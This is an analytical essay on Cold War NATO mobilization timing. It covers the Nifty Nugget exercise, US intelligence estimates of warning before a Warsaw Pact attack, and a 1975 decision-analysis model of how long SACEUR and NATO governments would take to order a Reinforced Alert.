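| Common M-day | Day 0 | Day 0 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 5 |
| Bundestag votes five days late | Day 0 | Day 5 | Day 2 | Day 8 | Day 10 |
| Congress votes five days late | Day 5 | Day 0 | Day 7 | Day 3 | Day 9 |

The division reaches the front two days after it has both its equipment and its transport. In the second case the American troops wait beside their tanks for six days, and Washington can do nothing to help them. If their supplies also came through a Belgian port, the date of Belgium's M-day could delay them too.

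The example is too rigid, because a division could drive part of the way, and the West German government would presumably have found some trains for it without waiting for the Bundestag. But Simons expected that the potential for conflicting demands on ports and railways "can increase exponentially" if the allies did not mobilize at about the same time. He also feared that a muddled mobilization might tempt the Pact to attack at the height of the confusion.

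Simons's analysis mostly assumes a common M-day. He explicitly sets aside what would persuade a government to mobilize and leaves out the concerns about national sovereignty that might delay its decision. His account therefore describes how mobilization would proceed once governments had ordered it, and any time ministers spent arguing beforehand would add to the delay. The laws he lists show that in Bonn and Washington those arguments would have taken place publicly, in a legislature.

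Another Congressional Budget Office study, *U.S. Ground Forces and the Conventional Balance in Europe* (Lussier, 1988), gives some idea of how much a few days mattered. It compared the two sides' ground forces under three sets of assumptions, scoring units by the number and quality of their weapons. Many analysts at the time thought NATO could hold if the Pact's advantage across the whole front stayed below a ratio somewhere between 1.2 to 1 and 2 to 1.

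When NATO mobilized at once, the ratio never rose above 1.3 to 1 in the first 90 days. When NATO started four days behind, it settled between 1.5 and 1.7 after the first two weeks. When NATO started a week behind, it passed 3.7 to 1 on the second day and never fell below 1.7. The comparison exaggerates the effect of the delay because Lussier also changed other assumptions. In the worst case, France stayed out of the war and the Soviet Union's least prepared divisions were ready much sooner. But her longest delay, seven days, was less than half the 1975 estimate.

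### Nifty Nugget

From October 10 to 30, 1978, the United States tested its part of these plans in Nifty Nugget, a command post exercise in which headquarters staffs made decisions and sent messages but no troops moved. The exercise simulated a conventional war in Europe. According to Air Force Magazine's *Up From Nifty Nugget* (1983), 24 military commands and 30 civilian agencies had to send some 400,000 men and 350,000 tons of ammunition across the Atlantic. The civilian agencies took part through a parallel exercise, REX-78. The evaluators at the Logistics Management Institute assumed that the President would begin the call-up on October 12, the third day.

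In the simulation, much of the reinforcement never arrived, and NATO lost the war. Creamer (2025), in *The Indispensable Role of Exercises in National Preparedness*, writes that the scale of the defeat shocked the government more than the defeat itself.

Some of the trouble was legal. Simons, who drew on newspaper reports of the exercise, writes that ammunition stocks in Europe were well below what the first divisions needed, but that players could not withdraw more from Army depots in the United States until a national emergency was declared. After the declaration, the ammunition competed with the troops for space on the same aircraft. A Defense Department report of June 1980, quoted in Air Force Magazine, found that the emergency powers of the military and civilian agencies were "neither comprehensive nor balanced" and could not be used without a declared emergency.

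The other problems would have remained even with a faster declaration. Plans for different regions relied on the same aircraft. Airfields lacked loading equipment, and the railroads could not bring tanks to the ports on schedule. When commanders changed their priorities, staff had to abandon the computerized loading plans and work by hand, which caused long delays. Planners had thought mainly about traffic toward Europe, but nearly a million American civilians had to return, and they overcrowded the bases where soldiers were waiting to leave. According to Creamer, the conscription system also failed.

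Air Force officials said afterward that moving all the outsize equipment by air might have taken ten times as many C-5 transports as the 77 they had. They stood to gain from a high estimate, and one officer told the magazine that the exercise had given the service "great political leverage" for its airlift programs. But the shortage was real, and Weeks and Maroni had already noted that only the C-5 could carry a tank.

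The exercise tested the European side of the plan much less. One question the evaluators drafted for the players was whether host-nation civilians "can be ordered" to do the transport, construction and ammunition handling that the Americans were counting on. Creamer describes the scenario as a simulated attack without notice, so the players also didn't face the hardest judgment in a slow crisis, which is whether to ask Congress or an ally to mobilize against an attack that might never come.

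In response to the failures, the Joint Chiefs of Staff created a Joint Deployment Agency in 1979 to bring the separate air, sea and land transport schedules together, according to the official history of USTRANSCOM, the American military's transport command. Simons wanted NATO to have a similar office to manage reinforcements from all the allies until SACEUR took command of them. He also proposed contracts with European firms to unload and move arriving troops before their governments had mobilized, and doubling the number of reservists the President could recall without declaring an emergency. In December 1980 the U.S. Congress raised that limit from 50,000 to 100,000.

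The American defense law for fiscal 2026 revives a mobilization exercise like Nifty Nugget, which was held in 1978. Katherine Kuzminski, a researcher who had urged senators to bring such exercises back, said in Military Times' *What is Nifty Nugget* (2025) that headlines in 1978 had called it a total failure, but that "as an exercise, it was not a failure."

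## How many days of warning intelligence agencies promised

The mobilization plans could help only if NATO started them early enough, so the allies needed to know how many days before an attack they would learn of it. American intelligence agencies estimated this number several times between 1978 and 1990. The CIA's 1978 assessment of how the Warsaw Pact would go to war was a National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 4-1-78. The Director of Central Intelligence, who headed the CIA, issued such estimates on behalf of all the main agencies, including those of the armed services. Where the agencies disagreed, the estimates recorded which agency held which view.

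### A warning without a prediction

The agencies first described an ideal warning. It would list the enemy's preparations, state how soon these would enable the enemy to go to war, relate them to the crisis, and conclude that war had become more likely. It would also give the time, place, manner and strength of the first attack, and it would convince national leaders.

They then settled for defining warning as two judgments "clearly conveyed to national decisionmakers": that the Pact was taking steps toward being able to fight, and that war had become more likely. This definition leaves out the enemy's plan of attack.

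Preparations for war would have been ambiguous, because Soviet leaders might order the same steps for defense or for action in another part of the world. Because of Soviet secrecy, the agencies also thought they were unlikely to get direct evidence of a decision to prepare for war before the Pact visibly began to do so. Even if an insider had reported such a decision to a NATO intelligence service, analysts would have struggled to evaluate the report without other evidence and would not have based a firm warning on it alone.

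The agencies expected to learn more as a crisis went on. Once ground units began moving to their first combat positions, analysts might be able to predict the scope, location and timing of the attack. The agencies treated such predictions as a separate task, called attack assessment, and left them out of the estimate.

### Warning within a day

The agencies needed one day to give a warning, counted from the start of the Pact's move to full readiness. Pact countries had two parallel alert systems, one for the armed forces and one for the government and economy, each with an "increased" stage followed by a "full" one. The agencies were only "reasonably confident" that they could report the increased stage within a day.

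The agencies were confident because the preparations they were watching for would be so large. The Warsaw Pact organized its wartime forces into fronts, each a group of armies with its own air and supply units. To attack with three fronts after eight days, it would have had to call up about 600,000 men in addition to the 950,000 ground troops already in the region, fill some 30 understrength divisions, and move about 56 divisions to their starting positions. American analysts tracked normal military and civilian activity in Eastern Europe almost as it happened, so they expected changes on this scale to stand out even if no single sign was conclusive.

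The Soviet Union would have tried to mislead NATO about the scope and purpose of its preparations. But elaborate deception needs long planning, and a hurried attack would have left little time for it. Soviet forces could also have jammed communications or destroyed intelligence satellites. The West would have lost information, but the agencies would have taken such an attack as a strong sign of war.

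The agencies' promise of a day is plausible for a mobilization this large, but it did not cover any weeks Soviet leaders might have spent debating whether to begin.

### Four ways to attack

The agencies worked out four options for an attack in Central Europe, each starting from the Pact's normal peacetime posture.

| Option | Force | Preparation time | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing start | 10 to 15 Soviet divisions, perhaps with several East German ones | Somewhat less than 24 hours | Reports within hours, but perhaps no final judgment before the fighting |
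| Two fronts | About 40 divisions | About 4 days | 3 days or more |
| Three fronts | 50 to 60 divisions | About 8 days | 7 days or more |
| Five fronts | About 90 divisions | About two weeks | About 12 days |

In the last three rows, warning time is only a day or two shorter than preparation time because the agencies subtracted only the time they needed to detect and report the preparations. By waiting longer, the Pact could gather a larger force but would give NATO more warning. The agencies thought Soviet leaders wanted both surprise and superior numbers, but would probably choose numbers if they had to give up one.

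Intelligence agencies saw virtually no chance of a standing-start attack by the Warsaw Pact. It would have provoked NATO to mobilize almost as soon as the Pact did, and it would have left the Soviet economy, population and nuclear forces unprepared for a larger war. If it had happened, Western intelligence would have reported the troop movements within hours. Analysts might still have failed to agree quickly on what the movements meant, because they considered such an attack so unlikely.

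All the agencies accepted the preparation times in the table, but they disagreed about which attack was most likely. The Army's intelligence chief expected an attack after four to eight days of preparation, when the Pact would have two or three fronts ready and, by the Army's calculation, its greatest advantage in numbers. Soviet military writings also stressed surprise. The other agencies expected at least eight days of preparation. They pointed out that there was no agreed way to calculate the balance of forces, and that by several other methods the Pact's advantage grew after the eighth day. They also thought that cautious Soviet planners would want supplies, reinforcements and working headquarters before attacking. For NATO, the dispute was about whether to plan for less than a week of warning.

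The agencies also disagreed about the two-front attack. The CIA and the State Department's intelligence bureau thought the Soviet Union would launch it with just four days of preparation only if it believed NATO was about to attack. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and the intelligence chiefs of the Army, Navy and Air Force thought it might do so for other reasons. For example, if the United States and West Germany partly mobilized to show resolve in a political dispute, Soviet leaders might see their bargaining position weakening and strike before NATO was ready.

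If the military agencies were right, a NATO alert could have triggered the kind of attack that left NATO the least time to prepare. The CIA agreed that the Pact would respond to a NATO mobilization with its own preparations, but it thought Soviet leaders would be especially reluctant to attack with a half-ready force once NATO had started to prepare. Better satellite photographs could not have settled the disagreement, because it was about what Soviet leaders would fear most in a future crisis.

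The table does not fit a slow build-up, in which the Pact might have spread some preparations over weeks or months, for example by calling up supply units a few at a time without declaring an alert. Western intelligence would probably have noticed each step within days. But analysts might have found the early steps hard to tell from exercises or routine improvements and, if NATO was also taking precautions, might not have known whether they were offensive or defensive. The agencies still expected to detect the final move to full readiness within a day, because the Pact would leave general mobilization and large troop movements until the end. By then it might need at least a day less to prepare than the table shows. A government would therefore have received several unclear warnings over a long period, then a clear one with less time left.

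### What the agencies changed in 1984

The agencies changed their approach in the next full estimate, the Director of Central Intelligence's *Warning of War in Europe* (NIE 4-1-84, 1984), and admitted to a "troubling inconsistency" in their earlier work. They had always thought that war would follow a severe crisis, in which the Pact would probably raise its readiness step by step, but they had calculated warning times as if the Pact would begin a crash mobilization on an ordinary day in peacetime. They now called this peacetime scenario an artificial construct that had produced a worst case. Readers had treated the resulting figures as the estimates' "bottom line", although the analysts thought the figures had "little relevance in a crisis".

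The agencies later made more allowance for things going wrong. The CIA's *Warning of War in Europe* (1984), a memorandum version of the same estimate, gives both a minimum preparation time and a more realistic one that allows for human error, breakdowns and bad weather. Two fronts would need at least five to six days, and more realistically seven to ten. Three would need at least eight to nine, and more realistically ten to twelve. Five would need at least 15 days and perhaps three weeks. The agencies based their warning times on the minimum figures and promised four or more days for two fronts, seven or more for three and at least 13 for five. They also thought only "a few divisions" could attack within a day, far fewer than the 10 to 15 estimated in 1978.

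These figures were not a true minimum, although planners use a worst case to learn the least time that NATO might have. If the Pact had already made many of its preparations during a crisis, the remaining ones would have taken less time than a crash mobilization from peacetime. Clear warning would then have come closer to the attack, though NATO would already have had earlier, if ambiguous, warnings.

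The agencies therefore redefined warning as a process in which they expected to send a series of assessments that became more specific as a crisis deepened. These would possibly come from several agencies and offer different interpretations. The agencies had no single document for telling the government that they agreed war was likely. Analysts would report up their own agencies' chains of command, and an informal "old boy network" would carry warnings and dissenting opinions between agencies.

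The agencies expected to agree throughout a crisis about what the Warsaw Pact's forces could do. They might not agree until late that the Pact intended to attack, because hostile intent "might become apparent only in the act of war itself." They warned that they might therefore be divided on the likelihood of war just when precautions would be most useful.

The agencies distinguished two kinds of warning. A *warning of war* meant telling policymakers that a state or alliance intended to go to war, or was preparing for war and following a course that substantially raised the risk of it. A *warning of attack* meant telling them that an adversary was preparing its forces and intended to attack soon, with the time, place and strength of the attack if possible. The agencies promised only a warning of war. They thought they could usually provide the details of an attack only late in a crisis.

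Soviet decision-making was one reason the date of an attack was hard to predict. The agencies believed that the Soviet leadership would probably start by ordering preparations, without setting a date or committing itself irrevocably to war. The final decision to attack might come only hours before the attack itself. In that case, an analyst trying to name the day two weeks ahead would have been predicting a decision the leadership had not yet made.

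Analysts had also never seen the Pact prepare for a war with NATO. They had watched Pact exercises and Soviet preparations to intervene in neighboring countries, most recently Afghanistan and Poland. This experience made them confident that they would soon notice preparations for war, though perhaps not the earliest steps. They could not be certain of always telling preparations for war from preparations for an exercise.

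The agencies argued that early warnings were worth sending even when they were uncertain. A government could respond to a tentative warning with cheap measures that might help prevent a war. As the evidence grew firmer, the measures would become more expensive and some opportunities would disappear. The system was therefore meant to give earlier but less certain warnings, which helped only if policymakers were willing to act on them.

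The agencies left the decision on when to act to policymakers, writing that "the capstone of the warning process is a policy decision, not an intelligence one." They could not predict when leaders would consider themselves adequately warned, and they told recipients not to expect a clear signal to act. A minister who waited for one might have waited until the attack.

This argument also suited the agencies. They wrote that the success of the warning process would depend largely on the decision whether to react, which placed much of the blame for a failure on the recipients. An agency that has issued many vague warnings can nearly always show that it gave one. But the agencies were right that the evidence alone would not settle the matter, and they had told their readers so in advance.

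### From two weeks to fifty days

The agencies raised their figures sharply in September 1989, in an update to the 1984 estimate that the CIA later published in a collection of documents from the end of the Cold War. They now thought the Pact would most likely attack with five or six fronts, four of them in the first wave. They believed they could give four to five weeks of warning of such an attack, and two to three weeks for a three-front attack, which they considered less likely.

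These figures did not allow for the Soviet withdrawals from Eastern Europe. In December 1988 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had announced large cuts, including the removal of six tank divisions. Moscow later raised the number of tanks to leave to 5,300, about half of all Soviet tanks in Central Europe. The agencies calculated that once the Soviet Union and its allies had completed their cuts, warning of the most likely attack would lengthen by about two weeks, because the Pact would have to replace the missing units with poorly manned divisions from the western Soviet Union.

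A memorandum of April 1990, *The Direction of Change in the Warsaw Pact* (NIC M 90-10002), set out the underlying preparation times. The table below combines them with the more realistic figures from 1984. In the second row, the 1984 figure is for a five-front attack and the later ones are for an attack with five or six fronts.

| Attack | 1984, without training | 1989 before the cuts, without training | 1989 before the cuts, with training | 1989 after the cuts, without training | 1989 after the cuts, with training |
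|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three fronts | 10 to 12 days | 7 to 14 days | 14 to 21 days | 9 to 16 days | 35 to 45 days |
| Five or six fronts | 15 to 21 days | 14 to 21 days | 28 to 35 days | 18 to 25 days | 40 to 50 days |

Training accounts for most of the increase. Without it, the estimates of the Pact's preparation times before the cuts were about the same in 1989 as in 1984. In 1984 the agencies wrote that newly filled divisions would need about 30 days to train to the minimum standard for an offensive, plus the time to move, but they left this training out of their main figures. They included it in 1989 because they now believed Soviet commanders, facing a stronger NATO, would consider an attack without it highly risky.

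The longer warning therefore depended on the judgment that Soviet leaders would be cautious. For attacks before the cuts, the agencies promised at least two weeks of warning of the large attack and at least one week of the smaller if Soviet leaders were desperate enough to send untrained reservists into battle. These figures are close to those of 1984.

The April 1990 memorandum also gives the agencies' September 1989 judgment that NATO would have "40 to 50 days of warning" of a four-front attack. The memorandum's own tables give 40 to 50 days as the Pact's preparation time after the cuts. The two numbers are nearly the same, since four to five weeks of warning plus about two more makes six to seven weeks. The day or so needed for detection hardly matters over so long a period. But the count starts when the Pact begins its preparations, and NATO would have had all those days only if its governments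 had recognized the preparations at once.

In estimating this figure, the agencies also assumed that the NATO allies would keep their forces at the existing level. If the allies made unilateral cuts, the Soviet Union might decide that it needed less preparation, and the warning would shrink. A government that cut its army because it expected seven weeks of warning could therefore have shortened that warning.

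By April 1990, events in Eastern Europe had made the calculation out of date. Soviet troops were due to leave Czechoslovakia and Hungary by mid-1991. East European armies had traditionally made up nearly half of the Pact's first wave, and Soviet planners could no longer count on them or on safe passage through their countries. The agencies thought these changes would probably lengthen the warning further.

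The new estimate became public at a Senate hearing on December 12, 1989. According to the Los Angeles Times' *E. European Events Outrun Intelligence Analysts, Panel Told* (1989), the estimate was five weeks or more of warning, whereas planners had assumed 10 to 14 days and some NATO scenarios had allowed only 48 hours. Under Secretary of Defense Paul Wolfowitz attributed the longer warning to better intelligence gathering and stronger NATO defenses, which would force the Soviet Union to mobilize on a large and visible scale.

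Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, complained that analysts had begun noticing the trends behind the estimate in early 1988 but nobody had told Congress about them. Wolfowitz conceded that the information from Eastern Europe was ambiguous and that agencies spent months disputing its meaning. The news was good, and nobody had to act overnight. In a crisis, analysts would surely have worked faster, but with the same kind of ambiguous evidence.

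### The days that belong to the recipient

The estimates were the time the Pact would need to prepare, minus the short time American analysts would need to notice. They did not subtract the time governments would need to respond. The agencies acknowledged this in 1984 by calling the promised days "decision and preparation time" and making the 13 days for a five-front attack conditional on a prompt reaction.

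If governments had taken five days to approve mobilization, a figure chosen only for illustration, a two-front attack could have begun before they finished, given the warning times of 1984. They would have had two days left to mobilize against a three-front attack and eight days against a five-front attack. With the warning times of September 1989, they would have had more than three weeks left. In 1975, Brown and colleagues had estimated a mobilization lag of 15 days, which was longer than any warning time the agencies promised before 1989, although they had calculated the lag for a slower build-up.

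The estimates also left out the step of passing a warning from Washington to the allies. The agencies defined warning as something they conveyed to national policymakers, and they generally gave "US and NATO" decision-makers the same number of days. The 1989 and 1990 documents, however, were marked Noforn, meaning officials could not release them to foreign nationals. In a crisis the United States would presumably have shared its warning in another form, but someone would have had to prepare that version, and the allies would have had to decide whether to trust it.

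Time also passes before the recipient of a warning starts to decide. The CIA's 1984 memorandum describes the warning process as ending when the policymaker is persuaded that an event is so likely that he should set other considerations aside and act. The agencies expected recipients to resist any warning that did not match their existing beliefs, so two governments could have received the same warning on the same day and acted on it a week apart.

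## A 1975 calculation of how long NATO would take to decide

American intelligence agencies estimated how many days of warning NATO would get, but not how many of those days would pass before the allies acted. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had already asked for that second estimate, for use in planning American forces and in the talks then under way with the Warsaw Pact on cutting troops in Central Europe. Brown and colleagues, four analysts at Decisions and Designs, a Virginia consulting firm, provided it in December 1975.

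The 1975 calculation estimated when NATO would go to Reinforced Alert in a single case, in which the Pact mobilized for 30 days and then attacked. It counted the days from when mobilization began. To estimate the delay up to SACEUR's request, it used decision analysis, which gives each possible event a probability and each outcome a value, then compares the options by their average value. Analysts normally use this method to advise someone on a choice, but here it served to predict what a sensible SACEUR would do. The estimate of the remaining delay, while the governments made up their minds, relied on the judgment of experienced military people. The paper calls the result illustrative and "certainly not definitive".

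### A scripted crisis

Brown and colleagues wrote a day-by-day script of intelligence reports that begins on February 1. The Pact starts to mobilize on February 5 (day 0) and attacks on March 7 (day 30). East-West relations steadily worsen, and Soviet warships become more active in the Baltic and the eastern Mediterranean. Unusual supply movements appear at about the time mobilization begins. In the second week the Soviet authorities arrest American and British embassy staff in Moscow, and on day 15 NATO learns that Soviet divisions are moving forward. The script contains no feints or deception, and the Pact attacks regardless of what NATO does.

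Six intelligence analysts played the part of SACEUR's intelligence staff. For each day, using only what the script had revealed so far, they estimated the chance that the Pact would attack, how long it had been mobilizing and how soon the attack would come. Their combined estimate of the chance of attack rose from 11 percent on the first day of the script to 98 percent on the eve of the attack. On day 0, when the Pact had only just begun mobilizing, they thought it had been doing so for nine days and would attack in 25 days.

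Officers with command experience then put values on the four basic outcomes.

| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| No attack, and NATO does not mobilize | 1,000 |
| No attack, but NATO mobilizes (a false alarm) | 995 |
| Attack after both sides have mobilized for 30 days | 100 |
| Attack after the Pact has mobilized for 30 days and NATO not at all | 0 |

A false alarm therefore lowers the score by 5 points, and meeting an attack wholly unprepared instead of fully ready lowers it by 100. The officers thought a SACEUR would rate complete unreadiness as 20 times worse than a false alarm. For partial readiness, Brown and colleagues drew curves between 0 and 100.

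The calculation also required an estimate of what would follow if NATO did not mobilize on a given day. If an attack was coming, a defense specialist predicted how many days later NATO would mobilize, and the predicted delay got shorter as the expected attack got closer. If no attack was coming, the calculation used a 5 percent chance that NATO would mobilize later anyway. These shortcuts kept the model usable, since following every possible turn of events would have required millions of estimates.

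### Two days worked through

On day 0 the analysts put the chance of an attack at 19 percent. Suppose NATO mobilizes that day. If the attack comes, the outcome is worth 89.9, a little short of 100 because the analysts believed the Pact had a nine-day start. If it doesn't come, NATO has raised a false alarm, worth 995. The average value of mobilizing is

0.19 × 89.9 + 0.81 × 995 = 823.0.

Suppose NATO waits instead. The specialist expected it to mobilize 6.9 days later if an attack was coming, and the lower readiness that would result is worth 77.6. If no attack is coming, waiting is worth 999.75, which is 1,000 less a 5 percent chance of losing 5 points. The average value of waiting is

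0.19 × 77.6 + 0.81 × 999.75 = 824.5.

Waiting is ahead by 1.5 points, so a SACEUR who accepted these figures would not yet have asked for a Reinforced Alert, but he would have by day 7.

| | Day 0 | Day 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of attack | 19% | 53% |
| Value if NATO mobilizes today and the attack comes | 89.9 | 78.2 |
| Value if NATO waits and the attack comes | 77.6 | 73.8 |
| Readiness lost by waiting | 12.3 | 4.4 |
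| Average value of mobilizing today | 823.0 | 509.1 |
| Average value of waiting | 824.5 | 509.0 |

Both averages fall by more than 300 points over the week because war has become much more likely, and war is terrible whether or not NATO is ready for it. The choice depends on the small gap between them. Day 7 is the first day when mobilizing has the higher average, by a tenth of a point, which is why the SACEUR lag is seven days.

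### When to stop waiting

The arithmetic reduces to a short rule. Call the chance of an attack p, and call the readiness lost by waiting R, which is the difference between the two values NATO could have if the attack comes. By mobilizing today NATO gains R if an attack is coming, and loses 999.75 − 995 = 4.75 points if it is not. SACEUR should therefore ask for mobilization when

p × R > (1 − p) × 4.75.

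On day 0 the left side is 0.19 × 12.3 = 2.34 and the right side is 0.81 × 4.75 = 3.85, so he waits. On day 7 the left side is 0.53 × 4.4 = 2.33 and the right side is 0.47 × 4.75 = 2.23, so he asks.

The left side hardly changed, because the chance of an attack had almost tripled while the benefit of mobilizing today had fallen to about a third of its earlier value, partly because the specialist now expected NATO to mobilize soon anyway. SACEUR crossed the threshold because the chance that he would be wrong had fallen.

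The rule can also be written as a threshold for p, 4.75 ÷ (R + 4.75), which is 28 percent on day 0 and 52 percent on day 7. Oddly, the commander demands more certainty as an attack gets closer, because the model assumes he believes the alliance will soon act without his having to press the matter today. If he had believed that NATO would not mobilize at all unless he asked at once, R on day 0 would have been about 90 and the threshold about 5 percent. The analysts' estimate of p was already above that on the first day of the script. The seven-day lag therefore comes in part from an assumption that the allies would be reasonably prompt, although the same study estimates that they would take another eight days.

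### The price of a false alarm

Brown and colleagues acknowledged that the 5-point penalty for a false alarm was open to dispute. They pointed out that one SACEUR might think one or two false alarms would destroy NATO politically, while another might think a false alarm did very little harm, or even expect the alliance to get credit for scaring off an attack.

Doubling the cost to 10 points doubles the last term of the rule, from 4.75 to 9.5. On day 7 the right side becomes 0.47 × 9.5 = 4.47, well above 2.33, so SACEUR keeps waiting. If R stayed at 4.4, he would need a 68 percent chance of attack before asking. The odds of an attack doubled about every three days in the first week of the script and somewhat more slowly after that, so the chance would have reached 68 percent three or four days later. He would probably have waited a little longer than that, because R was shrinking.

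Halving the cost to 2.5 points has a larger effect. The right side on day 0 falls to 0.81 × 2.375 = 1.92, which is less than 2.34, so he asks on day 0 or earlier. Officers could plausibly have disagreed by a factor of four about the cost of a false alarm, and they would then have recommended mobilization at least ten days apart on the same evidence. The figure of seven days is therefore not very reliable.

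The same calculation suggests one reason why governments might have been slower than their commander. A cabinet that put the loss from a false alarm at 20 points (an invented figure), four times as high as SACEUR does, would wait for an 81 percent chance of attack with R at 4.4. It would reach that point six to eight days after he reached his, even if it had the same reports, believed them all and reasoned just as well. Brown and colleagues suggested running their model for the other NATO parties in this way, but did not do it.

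### If the alert changes the enemy's mind

The values 1,000 and 0 do not appear in the rule. Brown and colleagues noted that they could have lowered the top two values from 1,000 and 995 to 200 and 195 without materially changing the result. This is possible only because they assumed that nothing NATO does can make a Pact attack more or less likely.

The results can change if mobilizing affects the chance of an attack. Suppose that mobilizing on day 0 would have lowered that chance from 19 to 18 percent. That reduction is worth about 9 points on the officers' scale, six times the margin by which waiting was ahead, so a reduction of less than a fifth of a percentage point would have been enough to favor mobilizing at once. On day 7, mobilizing led by only a tenth of a point, so if it had raised the chance of an attack by even a fiftieth of a percentage point, SACEUR should have waited. On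 the lower scale, with peace at 200, these break-even changes are about eight times larger but still small.

The model is therefore precise about the less important half of the problem. American agencies disagreed in their 1978 estimate about whether an alert would deter Soviet leaders or provoke them, and an effect of a quarter of a percentage point either way matters more than most of what the six analysts contributed. Brown and colleagues recognized this. They thought that a SACEUR who believed the Pact could still be dissuaded might ask three or four days earlier, and they listed scenarios in which the two sides react to each other as the more important extension of their work.

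They also recognized a smaller gap. The model finds the day on which SACEUR would want NATO to mobilize immediately, but governments would take time to act on his request. If he expected them to take eight days and wanted them mobilizing by day 7, he would have had to ask the day before the Pact began mobilizing. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which presented a similar model some forty years later, accounts for this kind of delay. Its analyst chooses between alerting a leader now and waiting to learn more, and the choice depends partly on how much lead time the response needs.

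### From the request to the approval

Brown and colleagues also asked experienced military people directly, and they too expected SACEUR to make his request at about this time. They thought it extremely doubtful that he would do so before day 3 or 4, and almost certain that he would by day 9. Their answers give the model only limited support, because officers had supplied the values that went into it, so agreement was to be expected.

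Brown and colleagues estimated the Council lag using informal military judgment rather than a model. They did not think they could treat 15 governments as one rational decision maker, and the methods for modeling an organization's delays needed more development than their contract allowed. Their judgment was guided in part by Graham Allison's book on the Cuban missile crisis, which explains government decisions by the routines and bargaining of the bureaucracies involved.

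The judges expected Military Vigilance and Simple Alert in the first days after the Pact began to mobilize. The request for a Reinforced Alert would follow between days 5 and 10. Between days 10 and 15, governments would review the intelligence again, ask for more, and begin some measures on their own. They would approve the Reinforced Alert between days 15 and 20.

The study gives two figures for the Council lag. Keeping strictly to their script, Brown and colleagues put it at approximately 10 days. In the script, news that Soviet divisions are moving forward arrives on day 15, and they thought it would almost certainly persuade the governments within a day or two, by day 17. When they allowed for reports arriving earlier or later than in the script, most of the essential evidence would have been available by about day 15, and the lag came to about eight days. Their summary uses the shorter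 figure, with a total of 15 days. The difference is well inside their own margin of error, since they thought NATO might have been left with anything from 9 to 21 days to mobilize, compared with 13 on the strict script.

There are reasons to think eight days is too long and reasons to think it is too short. In the judges' view, the central European governments would already have started many Reinforced Alert measures by day 13, and formal approval would partly have ratified what they were doing. A force that had spent ten days preparing would be much readier on day 15 than one starting from nothing, but the lag would be the same in both cases.

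The judges were estimating how cabinets in Bonn, Rome and Copenhagen would behave, apparently without consulting any Europeans. Brown and colleagues recommended showing the scenario to foreign nationals. They thought that talking to SACEUR's headquarters and to representatives of the major allies would improve the estimates more than any refinement of the mathematics. The judges also assumed that SACEUR would draw better conclusions from poor or ambiguous evidence than the governments would. This may well have been true, but the judges were military and could be expected to favor SACEUR's judgment.

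### Fifteen governments on the same day

A committee that needs unanimous agreement cannot act until its last member agrees. As an invented example, not taken from the 1975 study, suppose each of 15 governments is 95 percent likely to be ready to approve an alert by a certain day, and each decides independently. The chance that all 15 are ready is 0.95 to the 15th power, or 46 percent. With France outside the procedure, the chance that the other 14 are all ready would be 49 percent. For a 95 percent chance that all 15 are ready, each would have to be 99.7 percent likely to be ready.

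Suppose each of 15 governments needs anywhere from zero to eight days to decide, with every length of time equally likely. The average government is ready after four days, but the last one takes seven and a half days on average. The alliance can wait that long even if no single government is very slow.

But NATO governments were not independent. They read much the same intelligence, largely from American sources, and one piece of news could convince most of them at once, as the judges expected the Soviet divisions to do on day 15. Smaller allies would have watched Washington and Bonn. If all 15 governments always moved together, the chance that all were ready would be 95 percent, the same as for one government. For a case in between, suppose there is a 4 percent chance that a shared doubt holds every government back, and that if it doesn't, each government separately has about a 1 percent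 chance of hesitating for its own reasons. Each government is still 95 percent likely to be ready, and the chance that all 15 are ready is 82 percent.

Hesitation by one government and doubt shared by all 15 call for different remedies. The alliance can act despite one hesitant government if that government decides not to object, or if SACEUR goes directly to the governments concerned in an emergency. If only three governments had to approve, all three would be ready 86 percent of the time, even if they decided independently. Changing the voting rules would not remove a doubt that all 15 share.

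Governments could also have waited for each other, each willing to go second but not first. One government's hesitation would then spread, and the chance of all 15 agreeing on a given day could be lower than the example's 46 percent.

### Decision time beside warning time

In the only scenario Brown and colleagues worked out, approval would have come halfway through the build-up. The delay would have been damaging, but even at the slow end of the range, NATO would have begun to mobilize 9 days before the attack. This scenario contradicts the common claim that NATO's decision time far exceeded its warning time, so that the Council would still have been talking when the tanks crossed the border.

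The claim looks much stronger when compared with the warning times that the CIA and the other agencies promised three years later, which were all shorter than the 15-day lag. The eight-day Council lag alone is longer than the minimum warning they promised for an attack with two or three fronts.

Part of the mismatch comes from the scenario. A 30-day build-up was an old picture of the threat, and American intelligence was dropping it at about the time Brown and colleagues were using it. According to CIA's *Soviet Concepts for Initial Military Operations Against NATO in Central Europe* (1977), earlier assessments had treated an offensive by 85 to 90 divisions, after weeks of preparation, as the main threat. A national estimate of 1975 departed from them and judged that an attack would not necessarily follow a large-scale reinforcement from the Soviet Union. (The old picture came back in 1989,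 once the agencies counted training time.)

The 15-day lag in the slow scenario cannot simply be subtracted from a four-day crisis, because governments spent much of it waiting for evidence, which arrived as fast as the Pact prepared. In the script, the forward movement of Soviet divisions on day 15 convinced the governments. To attack with two fronts after four days, the Pact would have had to ready and position some 40 divisions in that time, so the governments would have seen such movement in the first day or two.

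Brown and colleagues valued full readiness at 100 however long the build-up lasted, so each day of delay in a short build-up loses a larger share of those points. This makes R larger for the same wait, so SACEUR should ask at a lower chance of attack.

Some of the delay would have been about as long in a fast crisis as in a slow one, because ministers have to be found, instructions have to reach the ambassadors, and in some countries parliament has to meet. How much of the 15 days was fixed in this way is unknown, but it matters a great deal. The table compares three possibilities, all of which fit the 1975 estimate for a 30-day build-up. In the first, the lag is always 15 days. In the second, it is always half of the Pact's preparation time. In the third, it is three days plus two-fifths of the preparation time. The last two rules are invented for the comparison.

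| Attack | Preparation time | Warning time | Left to mobilize: lag always 15 days | Left to mobilize: lag half of preparation | Left to mobilize: mixed lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fronts | 4 days | 3 days or more | None | 2 days | None |
| Three fronts | 8 days | 7 days or more | None | 4 days | About 2 days |
| Five fronts | 14 days | About 12 days | None | 7 days | About 5 days |
| The 1975 scenario | 30 days | 29 days | 15 days | 15 days | 15 days |

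The common claim is true under the first rule but not the second. The mixed lag seems the most plausible description of how cabinets work, and under it NATO would have had no time left against the fastest attack and a few days against the others.

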